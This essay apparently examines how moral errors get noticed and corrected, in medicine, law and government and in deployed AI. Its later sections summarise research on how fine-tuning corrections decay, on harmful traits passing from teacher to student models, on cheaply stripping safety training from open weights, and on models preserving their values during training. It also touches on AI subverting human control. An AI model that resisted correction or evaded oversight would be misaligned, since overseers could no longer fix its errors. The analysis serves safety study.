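Medicine offers a way to estimate how much delay comes from ordinary inertia, because doctors often have to give up treatments that nobody defends on moral grounds. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 "medical reversals" among 3,017 trials, meaning established practices that a trial had found no better than an older or simpler alternative. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, about 24% ended in a reversal.

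National guidelines, for example, recommended elastic stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke, mainly because the stockings seemed to work in other patients. When researchers tested thigh-length stockings on about 2,500 stroke patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not, and the wearers had more complications.

The 24% shows that a profession can be confidently wrong about many things at once, even where it has no motive to deceive itself about who matters. It doesn't follow that a quarter of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt.

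Doctors are also slow to drop a practice after the evidence turns against it. Tatsioni (2007) found that researchers went on supporting medical claims that large trials had contradicted. According to HealthDay's *Observational Studies Often Overshadow Clinical Research*, about 62% of citations in 2006 were favourable for each of two such claims, that beta-carotene protects against cancer and that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, though the samples were small (16 and 47 articles respectively). *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that some patients with brain injuries still receive fluids with albumin, a blood protein, even though trials showed that this harms them.

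Medical practices outlast the evidence against them for reasons also seen in the moral cases. Health managers interviewed for *Evidence is not enough* said that staff ignored negative reviews of a practice because they had used it for years and liked it, and that some managers kept a practice because offering it helped them recruit skilled staff. *Paracetamol*, a history of the painkiller's reputation, adds that a negative trial may not be enough to stop an established treatment, which takes separate work. Some of the delay in correcting moral errors is probably due to this inertia. A gap of several years between good evidence and changed practice, as in newborn surgery, therefore does not by itself show that doctors cared too little about babies, though the 88-year gap over slavery needs another explanation.

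Governments take still longer to admit a wrong than to stop committing it. Zoodsma and Schaafsma (2022), in *Examining the 'age of apology'*, collected 329 political apologies by 74 countries for human rights violations and found that on average more than a generation passed before a country apologized. In one of the longest delays, Portugal's president apologized in 1995 for the persecution of Jews during the Inquisition, over 500 years earlier. Australia stopped removing Aboriginal children from their families around 1970 but apologized only in 2008, after a national inquiry and a change of government. The American apologies for Tuskegee and redlining came 25 and 59 years after the formal reversals, which is not unusual compared with these cases.

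Apologies have become much more common in the last two decades, mostly in countries that are liberal democracies or are becoming them. This suggests that governments are more willing to apologize, but not that they notice wrongs sooner, because many of the apologies concern wrongs that ended long ago. The average also leaves out governments that have not yet apologized.

### Theories of how moral change happens

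The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) holds that moral arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed against American slavery because power had biased the people those arguments were meant to persuade. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she describes social movements as the means of correcting such biases. British abolitionists worked out how to run such a movement, using local chapters, petitions and published evidence. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells her example of John Newton, the author of the hymn *Amazing Grace*. Newton was devout but captained slave ships without scruple, and he came to look back on this with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

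Anderson's account fits the Quakers well, since the committee that blocked antislavery writing consisted mainly of slave owners. It also fits the English campaign against marital rape in the 1970s and 1980s. But American feminists had organized against the same rule in the 1850s and lost, so a movement is not enough. A movement is not always necessary either, since bankers were never an oppressed group and newborns depended on one mother and a few researchers. Anderson also says that movements can be regressive, and asks what distinguishes those that lead to moral learning.

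Part of the answer, in Anderson's *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge a change by the process that produced it rather than assume that the new view is right. She recommends reducing bias and running "experiments in living", in which people try out a different norm and see how it goes. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as such experiments, in which former slaves fought over what free labour would mean. Experiments explain cases that reducing bias does not. Florentine bankers showed that a city could live on credit, and a Boston hospital showed that kidney specialists could manage without the race adjustment. However, such trials teach little if the people running them never hear from the people made worse off.

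Kwame Anthony Appiah, another philosopher, agrees that arguments alone do not end bad practices, but gives the main role to honour. His examples are duelling, the binding of Chinese girls' feet and British slavery. According to *The Honor Code* in the Barnes & Noble Review, he found that people knew the arguments against each practice long before it ended, and that it ended when they came to see it as shameful. Footbinding collapsed fastest. In one conservative district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919, after reformers had persuaded educated Chinese that the custom made their country ridiculous.

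Those figures come from a historian of slavery who reviewed Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer admires the book but thinks one cause cannot explain so much. The reviewer points out that moral arguments against slavery did change, as Quakers and Methodists became more sensitive to suffering, and that Chinese reformers had a new argument about competing with stronger nations. The same objection applies to some of the eight cases. The fentanyl trial gave doctors a new reason to change their practice, and theologians changed the argument over usury when they accepted that lenders could be compensated for gains they had forgone.

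Concern for honour can also delay correction. Most members of the 1969 Tuskegee committee worried about how the study would look, so they wanted to manage the criticism rather than stop the study. Reputation is also part of the reason the Church is reluctant to say that its councils erred. Shame seems to help once outsiders know about a wrong, but before that it gives an institution a reason to hide it. The philosopher Bina more cautiously argues that moral progress usually comes from movements, ideas, technology and economic change acting together. This is almost certainly true of the eight cases, but it does little to explain why some would be reversed faster than others.

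Philip Kitcher focuses more on who takes part. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he argues that past progress on slavery and women's opportunities was needlessly slow, though acceptance of same-sex love came notably faster. He thinks societies would do better to include everyone a problem affects in conversations about it. Nobody at the 1969 meeting spoke for the Tuskegee men, and it is hard to believe the reviewers could have called them volunteers to their faces. The Quaker meetings that put off the question of slavery likewise included no slaves.

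Yet the Quakers were already good at patient conversation, and requiring general agreement gave slave owners a veto. Including the people they had excluded would have helped only if the meeting had also stopped the owners from blocking a decision. *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded* (Lalumera, 2025) identifies a related tension in Kitcher's theory, which requires both that everyone be included and that they behave virtuously. Newborns can't speak for themselves, so someone else must do it for them. Kitcher accepts this for future generations, whom he would include through imagination. But doctors had imagined that babies felt nothing during surgery, and hormone measurements were needed to correct them.

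Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), expects more from institutions than from changes of heart. He takes up the philosopher Joseph Heath's idea of "slow institutions", deliberately slow procedures that make people stop and look at evidence, because quick intuition serves them badly on unfamiliar problems. The ChatGPT update closely fits this account. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up ratings that users gave on impulse, and it lacked a slow institution such as a required test for flattery before release. The kidney task force, which compared more than 20 formulas before choosing one, is an example of the slow approach succeeding.

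But slow deliberation is also how the Church kept the usury ban and how English lawyers kept Hale's rule. Theologians examined contracts carefully for centuries, but they were applying a principle that they were not free to reject. A slow procedure helps when people can use it to question the norm itself and bring in new evidence, and otherwise it mostly protects existing norms. Sauer also concedes that such institutions are hard to establish, because explaining why people need them takes the patience that the institutions are supposed to supply.

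His larger claim is that social change is "biased in favor of moral improvement". The eight reversals cannot support this claim, because only errors that were eventually corrected were selected. Slavery is a better test, because so many societies practised it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that many of them questioned slavery, but that a lasting campaign to ban it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. He argues that if abolition had been inevitable, other societies should have produced such campaigns independently. This is hard to test because the British movement spread and gave later campaigns an example to follow. Still, one independent campaign that lasted, in several thousand years, suggests that some moral errors persist until an unlikely combination of people and circumstances ends them.

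## Whether widespread AI use would help or hinder noticing an error

Several of the eight errors came to light because somebody disagreed with the people around them, and others because somebody put together figures that nobody had compared. If most people take advice from the same few AI models, fewer of them may arrive at an unusual moral view, so this kind of disagreement could become rarer. But widespread AI use could also make it easier to find errors in the second way, because models can search old records far faster than office staff can, and those records may contain evidence of harm that nobody has had time to find.

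### Old text and new moral language

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that language models could hold back moral change. Social movements succeed partly by changing how people describe events. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and wrote or updated articles about earlier ones. A model trained before such a shift has learned the older descriptions, and software that relies on it will keep producing them. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock" and doubted that developers could avoid it by retraining, because fully retraining a large model often enough to keep up would probably cost too much even for a big company.

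Updating models has proved easier than that. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour twice within a week in April 2025. Developers can also change a model's values without retraining it from scratch. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models before and after the later training in which developers shape behaviour. The models had already learned from raw text to distinguish moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and the later training selectively altered those distinctions.

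The bias also seems to run in a different direction from the one Bender and colleagues feared. They expected misogynistic and white supremacist views to be overrepresented. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a small sample of questions, finds that most models give more weight than the average American adult does to the moral concerns that liberals stress, and that companies' more capable models are further from that average. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) similarly finds that models present most topics as more acceptable, and cultures as more alike, than global surveys do.

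The danger remains because liberal norms can be mistaken too. Developers can only train in views they already hold, and retraining does not help a model learn about movements that leave few documents, a problem Bender and colleagues also warned about. For example, a model trained on the law books of 1970 would have learned almost nothing about the 1850s feminist campaign against marital rape.

### People learning from models that learn from people

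Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI could entrench beliefs through a feedback loop. Models learn from what people write and which answers people prefer. People then adopt some of what the models tell them, and later models learn from those people. A user who hears a popular opinion from a chatbot may take it as independent confirmation, even though it partly repeats what similar users told the model earlier.

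The formal model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new, imprecise measurement. The AI pools the people's current beliefs, giving each person's confidence a weight of λ₁. Each person then combines the AI's belief with their own, giving the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself, and a weight of 0.1 means counting the other party's confidence at a tenth.

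The people go wrong by counting evidence twice, because the AI's belief already contains their own. Each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back, the confidence that comes from this double counting grows or shrinks by a factor of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, fresh measurements outweigh the double counting and everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the false confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people and both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the group converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost surely settle on a false value.

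Even with millions of users, the product need not exceed 1, because the weights probably shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of a single person, then λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1) and the product equals λ₂, so the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of its users, both of which would pull the group back towards the truth.

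Moral questions have no measurements in this sense. The nearest equivalent is probably first-hand experience of a harm, such as a wife's or a patient's. If so, lock-in is a danger when people give their own experience too little weight relative to what the AI tells them.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions and the people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions ended near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started out split, with an average near 0.5, but were bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds.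 However, the same model played every part, so some of the convergence may come from its tendencies. The researchers also told it how far to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

To study real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score is high if two random concepts from users' messages are far apart on the tree.

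Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The results for new model versions were more consistent, with the trend in diversity bending downwards on all three switching dates with enough data. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users estimated falls in all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

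Even if the new versions caused these falls, they may not have done so through the feedback loop. A new version might change what people use it for by being better at some tasks or refusing others, without having learned anything from users' earlier opinions. The score also measures which subjects people raise rather than what they think about them, and a user who stops asking about religion may not have changed his beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say they don't know why the falls occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized trials. The usage data are therefore weak support for the hypothesis, and the formal model is more useful for showing what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold.

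### Whether chatbots shift moral judgements

Experiments give clearer evidence that people adopt moral views from a chatbot. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, then again a week later after discussing each one with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot argued from moral rules with about half of them and from overall consequences with the rest. Each group moved towards its chatbot's approach. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier answers, but in a second experiment the chatbots also affected opinions on public policy.

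In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise those below it. The average of the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The average of those it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than one that discussed other matters, so they may not have noticed that it was trying to change their ratings.

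Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Their main comparison could not rule it out, because it averaged high and low ratings that would have drifted in opposite directions.

In another experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed their judgement of a dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. The experiment had no comparison group reading arguments from people, so it cannot show that AI is more persuasive than people.

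In all these studies, the researchers had told the chatbot which way to argue or set it to disagree, which ordinary chatbots don't consistently do. The results show that many users would probably follow a widely used model that leaned one way, but they don't show that everyday use moves people towards any particular morality. A model's influence could also spread a correction, since Teng's chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient about a wrong.

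### How alike the advice is

Influence on individuals would do less to suppress dissent if the models disagreed with one another, but on most questions tested so far they mostly agree. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same moral verdict 91.2% of the time, slightly more than the 88.1% for human annotators, though the models and the annotators often based the same verdicts on different moral grounds. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, however, finds consistent differences between companies in how much weight their models give to particular concerns.

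Models differ more from people when people are divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes a 2024 study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models mostly shared the majority's preferences, but they chose the preferred option almost every time, while people's answers were more mixed. If 60% of people favour one option, a model like this may recommend it to nearly everyone who asks. The other 40% will seldom hear their view from the model, and objections to an accepted norm usually begin as minority views. A developer could check for this with the method in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which is to ask a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human answers and compare the two sets of verdicts.

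There is less evidence that people's own opinions and writing are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models made people's creative ideas more similar and narrowed the range of their opinions, but they consider such laboratory tasks unrepresentative of normal use. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions seemed reassuring about flattery but is more worrying on this question, because their ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This convergence is welcome if the chatbot supplied facts people had missed, but it would also happen if everyone received the same mistaken advice.

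### Searching five million pages of deeds

AI has already helped document one of the wrongs in this history. Racial covenants, the deed clauses that the FHA once recommended, have been unenforceable since 1948 and illegal since 1968, but the wording stayed in the records. California long let homeowners apply to have it removed, but only a handful in Santa Clara County did. In 2021 the state ordered every county to find and strike out the clauses. Two employees read 89,000 of Santa Clara County's 84 million pages and found about 400 covenants. At that pace, one person would have needed about 1.4 million hours to read the rest.

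*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with the county to automate the search. They converted scanned pages to text, trained Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, on roughly 3,000 labelled pages, and compared it with other methods on 739 more.

| Method | Flagged pages that really had a covenant | Pages with a covenant that it found |
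|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keywords, allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 100% | 99.4% |

Keyword searches worked poorly because scanning errors garbled words such as "Caucasian", and because "white" is also a surname and a common word in street names. The trained model processed 5.2 million pages in six days for about $258 in computing costs. Reading them by hand would have taken about 86,700 hours, more than 40 years for one full-time employee, and cost $1.4 million at the minimum wage.

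The full archive was harder than the test. The model wrongly flagged some deeds from the 1970s whose clauses banned racial discrimination, because it had seen nothing like them in training. The researchers therefore discarded low-confidence results. In a random sample of 200 of the remaining results, two were wrong. Nobody knows how many covenants the model missed across the archive, since the county's test pages all came from before the 1940s. County lawyers check every clause before anyone strikes it out, and had confirmed more than 4,500. The county also keeps the original wording, so the correction does not destroy the evidence.

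The search found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants, dated between 1907 and 1974. Ten developers were responsible for roughly a third of them. Although covenants are usually described as purely private discrimination, the city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold burial plots reserved for white people. One deed could cover a whole neighbourhood, so the researchers also counted the lots on old maps. They first estimated that covenants applied to one in four of the county's properties in 1950, then raised this to one in three in the journal version (Surani et al., 2026).

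Permission to read the records was almost as important as the software. California counties charge for copies of deeds, and buying these pages might have cost over $13 million, so the project depended on the county agreeing to share them. An institution with something to hide could refuse to share its records. The model also searched for racial wording, so it could easily miss a clause that excluded people without mentioning race. In 1927, for example, Michigan's highest court read a ban on buyers "injurious to the locality" as excluding Black people.

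### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Everyone involved in the deed search already recognized the wrong they were looking for. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether AI could learn how moral views change, so that it would not simply reinforce present ones. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to adapt Meta's Llama 3 models, producing a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. They then scored each model on 19 aspects of morality and outlook, using about 5,100 questions.

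The models stand in for people of each century in three tests. The first measures whether an AI system can keep up as values change, and the second measures whether it can predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI system and the simulated people influence each other, and the score depends on whether the people's values still move towards those of later centuries.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tried two approaches. One repeatedly retrained the AI system on the preferences of the current century. The other projected the past trend forward, either in a straight line or along a curve, and trained the system on the predicted preferences. Projection gave little advantage. In the test of anticipating later values, the best system without projection scored 31.7 and the best with it scored 31.3. In the test of mutual influence, projection along a curve scored slightly higher, at 39.0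 to 38.6. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

Unlike tests that use only present-day values, these tests can compare training methods under simulated moral change, but they are a poor guide to how people in the past thought. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the researchers acknowledge that the century models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Llama 3 was also trained on modern text before they adapted it, so even the "thirteenth-century" model probably reflects some later values.

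Even with perfect data, the second and third tests would reward closeness to later values, whether or not those values are better. An AI system that projected American opinion forward in 1927, the year of *Buck v. Bell*, might well have predicted more enthusiasm for compulsory sterilization. *ProgressGym* could help developers build models that adapt when people change their minds, but they cannot use it to identify which present norms are mistaken.

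### Which ways of noticing gain and lose

AI has helped most with searching records. The evidence is also strongest here, because a county has used AI on a real archive and checked the results. With similar tools, the economists who reconstructed the FHA's lending from land records could probably have covered many more than three cities. But AI cannot search records that were not kept, such as the location records the FHA destroyed.

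Widespread AI use would probably reduce dissent, though the evidence is indirect. Chatbots can shift people's moral judgements for at least two weeks, and models tend to give one answer where people give several. Nobody has yet shown that a population using AI produces fewer objectors. Institutions may also find it harder to learn from each other's example. English judges could look to Scotland, and other hospitals to Boston, because somebody there had decided differently. Institutions that consult the same model are less likely to differ, but the leading models agree with one another only slightly more than people do, so this effect may be small so far.

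User complaints should still expose an obvious fault within days, as they did in April 2025, but they probably won't expose an error that most users share.

AI's effect on the questions newcomers ask is harder to predict. A student with Cameron Nutt's doubts about the kidney formula might now ask a chatbot instead of a teacher. The chatbot could repeat the standard explanation, which might end the inquiry, or point out how weak the evidence for it was, which would expose such errors sooner than a lecture does.

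Better search tools cannot fully make up for a loss of dissent, because someone has to suspect a wrong before anyone looks for it. Santa Clara County recorded more than 600 racial covenants in 1928. A clerk with today's software could have found them all that year, but would have had no reason to search unless someone suspected the covenants were wrong.

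## Whether a mistaken norm in deployed AI could be undone

Once a developer accepts that its AI model applies a mistaken moral norm, removing the norm looks much easier than reversing most of the older errors, which required thousands of judges, lenders or doctors to change what they did. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. No local official can hold up such a change the way many Southern school authorities delayed desegregation after Brown v. Board of Education. But the norm is fully removed only if the correction lasts and the company controls every copy of the model.

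### How well a correction lasts

Developers usually change a model's norms by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such changes are easily undone, because a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its earlier behaviour when someone trains it again. They call this tendency elasticity.

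Their measure is how well a model compresses a set of texts. A model that predicts a text accurately can encode it in fewer symbols, so its compression of the fine-tuning examples indicates how much of the fine-tuning remains. Suppose a model has learned from a huge body of general text and a small set of examples of good behaviour, and someone then trains it on a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

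size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

If a model is trained on 10,000 times as much general text as examples of good behaviour, training it on new data does roughly 10,000 times as much damage to the good behaviour as to what it learned from the general text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

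They tested the idea in two ways. First, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved three successive versions of each, and trained the versions to imitate one another. In all 27 comparisons, moving a model back to an earlier version produced a lower training error than moving it forward, though the difference ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers deteriorated faster at first and then levelled off. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models that had learned from a larger amount of general text.

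These models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the derivation assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data. The second test also trained models directly towards bad behaviour, so it cannot cleanly distinguish a return to old behaviour from the learning of new behaviour. A corrected model stays corrected until someone trains it again, but developers and their customers often do. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

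If models do have this elasticity, how hard it is to remove a mistaken norm depends on where the norm came from. A norm absorbed from an enormous body of old text would be hard to remove permanently, because any correction is small by comparison. The flattery of April 2025 came from a late stage of training, so elasticity would have helped to remove it. Some models have also behaved during training in ways that preserved their existing values.

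### Norms that pass from one model to another

A correction may come too late if other models have already learned from the faulty one. Companies often train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has generated. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue short lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything except numbers. A student built on the same base model was trained on these lists and then often named the owl as its favourite animal.

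Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model, and it largely vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

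Feng and colleagues repeated the work but tuned the speed of training separately for each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, the student model named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest add-on, but only 3% of the time when they adjusted the whole model instead. Adjusting the whole model could also transfer the preference, but it took far more data. They reported the result from whichever training speed produced the strongest effect, so the 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

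Commercial developers use a lot of generated data, and the amount matters. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained student models on data from a teacher model made to behave malevolently. The students gave unsafe answers 11% of the time after 10,000 examples and 34% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. A company that tested only a small batch of generated data could therefore miss the problem.

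Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a trait closer to a moral norm than a preference for owls. They trained one version of a model to accept harm to people when that served its task, and another to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen then trained smaller models, built on different base models from the teacher's, on the correct answers from one version or the other. They tested these smaller models on scenarios in which an AI agent had to choose between completing its task and avoiding a stated risk to people. One of them, IBM's Granite, avoided the harm in 52% of scenarios if it had learned from the cautious teacher and in 28% if it had learned from the other. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and Granite showed almost no effect in that case.

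Tang and Yen then tried to correct two of the students. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each avoided harm.

| Student | Teacher | Before correction | After training on safe answers | After training on pairs of better and worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Ordinary | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Granite | Harm-accepting | 28% | 4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary | 46% | 3% | 52% |
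| Qwen2.5 | Harm-accepting | 31% | 3% | 39% |

Training on pairs of answers helped every student, but those with the harm-accepting teacher still did worse than the others. Having another model reword the teacher's answers did not remove the difference either. Training on safe answers alone made the results much worse, so a developer cannot assume, without testing, that a standard correction works.

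A norm could therefore survive in student models after a developer had corrected the teacher model, much as Hale's rule survived in India after England dropped it. A developer that records which model generated its training data can find and retrain its own student models, but it cannot retrain those of other developers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can then withdraw all the copies. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

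The developer also can't track how the model is used after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central way to observe how people use or adapt downloaded weights. People also combine and modify the weights, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how one release becomes a family of systems that its creator knows nothing about. It also reports that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars are enough to remove safety training. Open models are not marginal products, since the *International AI Safety Report* put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones.

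Open weights also help with correction, because outsiders can look for a bad norm and remove it without the developer's permission. A hospital that disliked a model's advice could fix its own copy, much as Beth Israel fixed the kidney formula it used. But local fixes to the formula left American hospitals with conflicting versions until there was a national standard. A developer of open models cannot impose such a standard on people who already have copies.

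### Who may change the norms

With a closed model, deciding on a correction may be harder than carrying it out. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the norms they want their models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, Anthropic warns that parts of its thinking may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect" and promises to revise the document. Few of the older institutions said anything like this about a norm while they were enforcing it.

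The constitution treats ethical questions as open, like unsolved problems in physics or mathematics. But it places the requirement not to undermine legitimate human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgement. Askell and colleagues argue that because training is imperfect, a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. They present this ranking as suited to the current period and expect to give Claude more independence later.

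OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

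Models that followed the two documents would probably respond differently to a shared moral error. Faced with the American doctors of 1961 who hid cancer diagnoses, a model that puts faithfulness to instructions first would more readily help them write reassuring letters. A model with more ethical independence might object, but only if its training had given it better views than the doctors had. If its views were worse, it would push everyone who used it toward them.

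Independence could also make a model harder to correct. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because they fear that a model with long-term goals might decide to subvert human control for the greater good. The October changes have made OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches more similar, since both companies now rely on the model's judgement, subject to human oversight.

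Publishing these documents gives outsiders no power to demand a change. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models when it wrote the constitution. Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report closes with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust elects a majority of the company's board, as Fortune reported in October 2026, but it does not rule on individual norms.

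In at least one experiment, members of the public wrote the rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a research model on the result. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model with similar abilities. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. So the public can write workable norms, but the company decided how many to adopt.

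Public input could catch some errors that experts miss. For example, most Americans opposed hiding cancer diagnoses from patients well before doctors did. Public input would help much less with an error that most of the public shared.

### The argument that AI could make values permanent

In every case so far, people could still change their minds later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this possibility. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

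They first argue that people could preserve an AI system that understood a set of values in detail and put new moral questions to it indefinitely, whereas nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new dilemma. Keeping several copies would protect the system from decay. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at some point in the data, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

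An institution also needs staff who carry out its values. Human staff have aims of their own. AGI systems could do all the work instead, and they would share the institution's aims if someone solves the problem of giving AI the intended goals. Their aims might still drift as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could refer hard decisions to a freshly reset copy of the original system, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A very cautious institution could even forbid the kinds of philosophical thinking that might change its values.

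Finally, the institution would have to survive. If most of the world's military and economic powers set it up and let it defend itself, it could store copies in many places and watch for rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They consider their arguments about storage and survival solid, but are less certain of their argument about faithful staff. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build it.

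They also list what has upset regimes in the past, including the deaths of leaders and the influence of other countries. Both helped end older errors. The Quakers got new leaders, and English judges had Scotland's example. An institution staffed by AI systems that never age, in a world with no independent neighbours, would face neither pressure.

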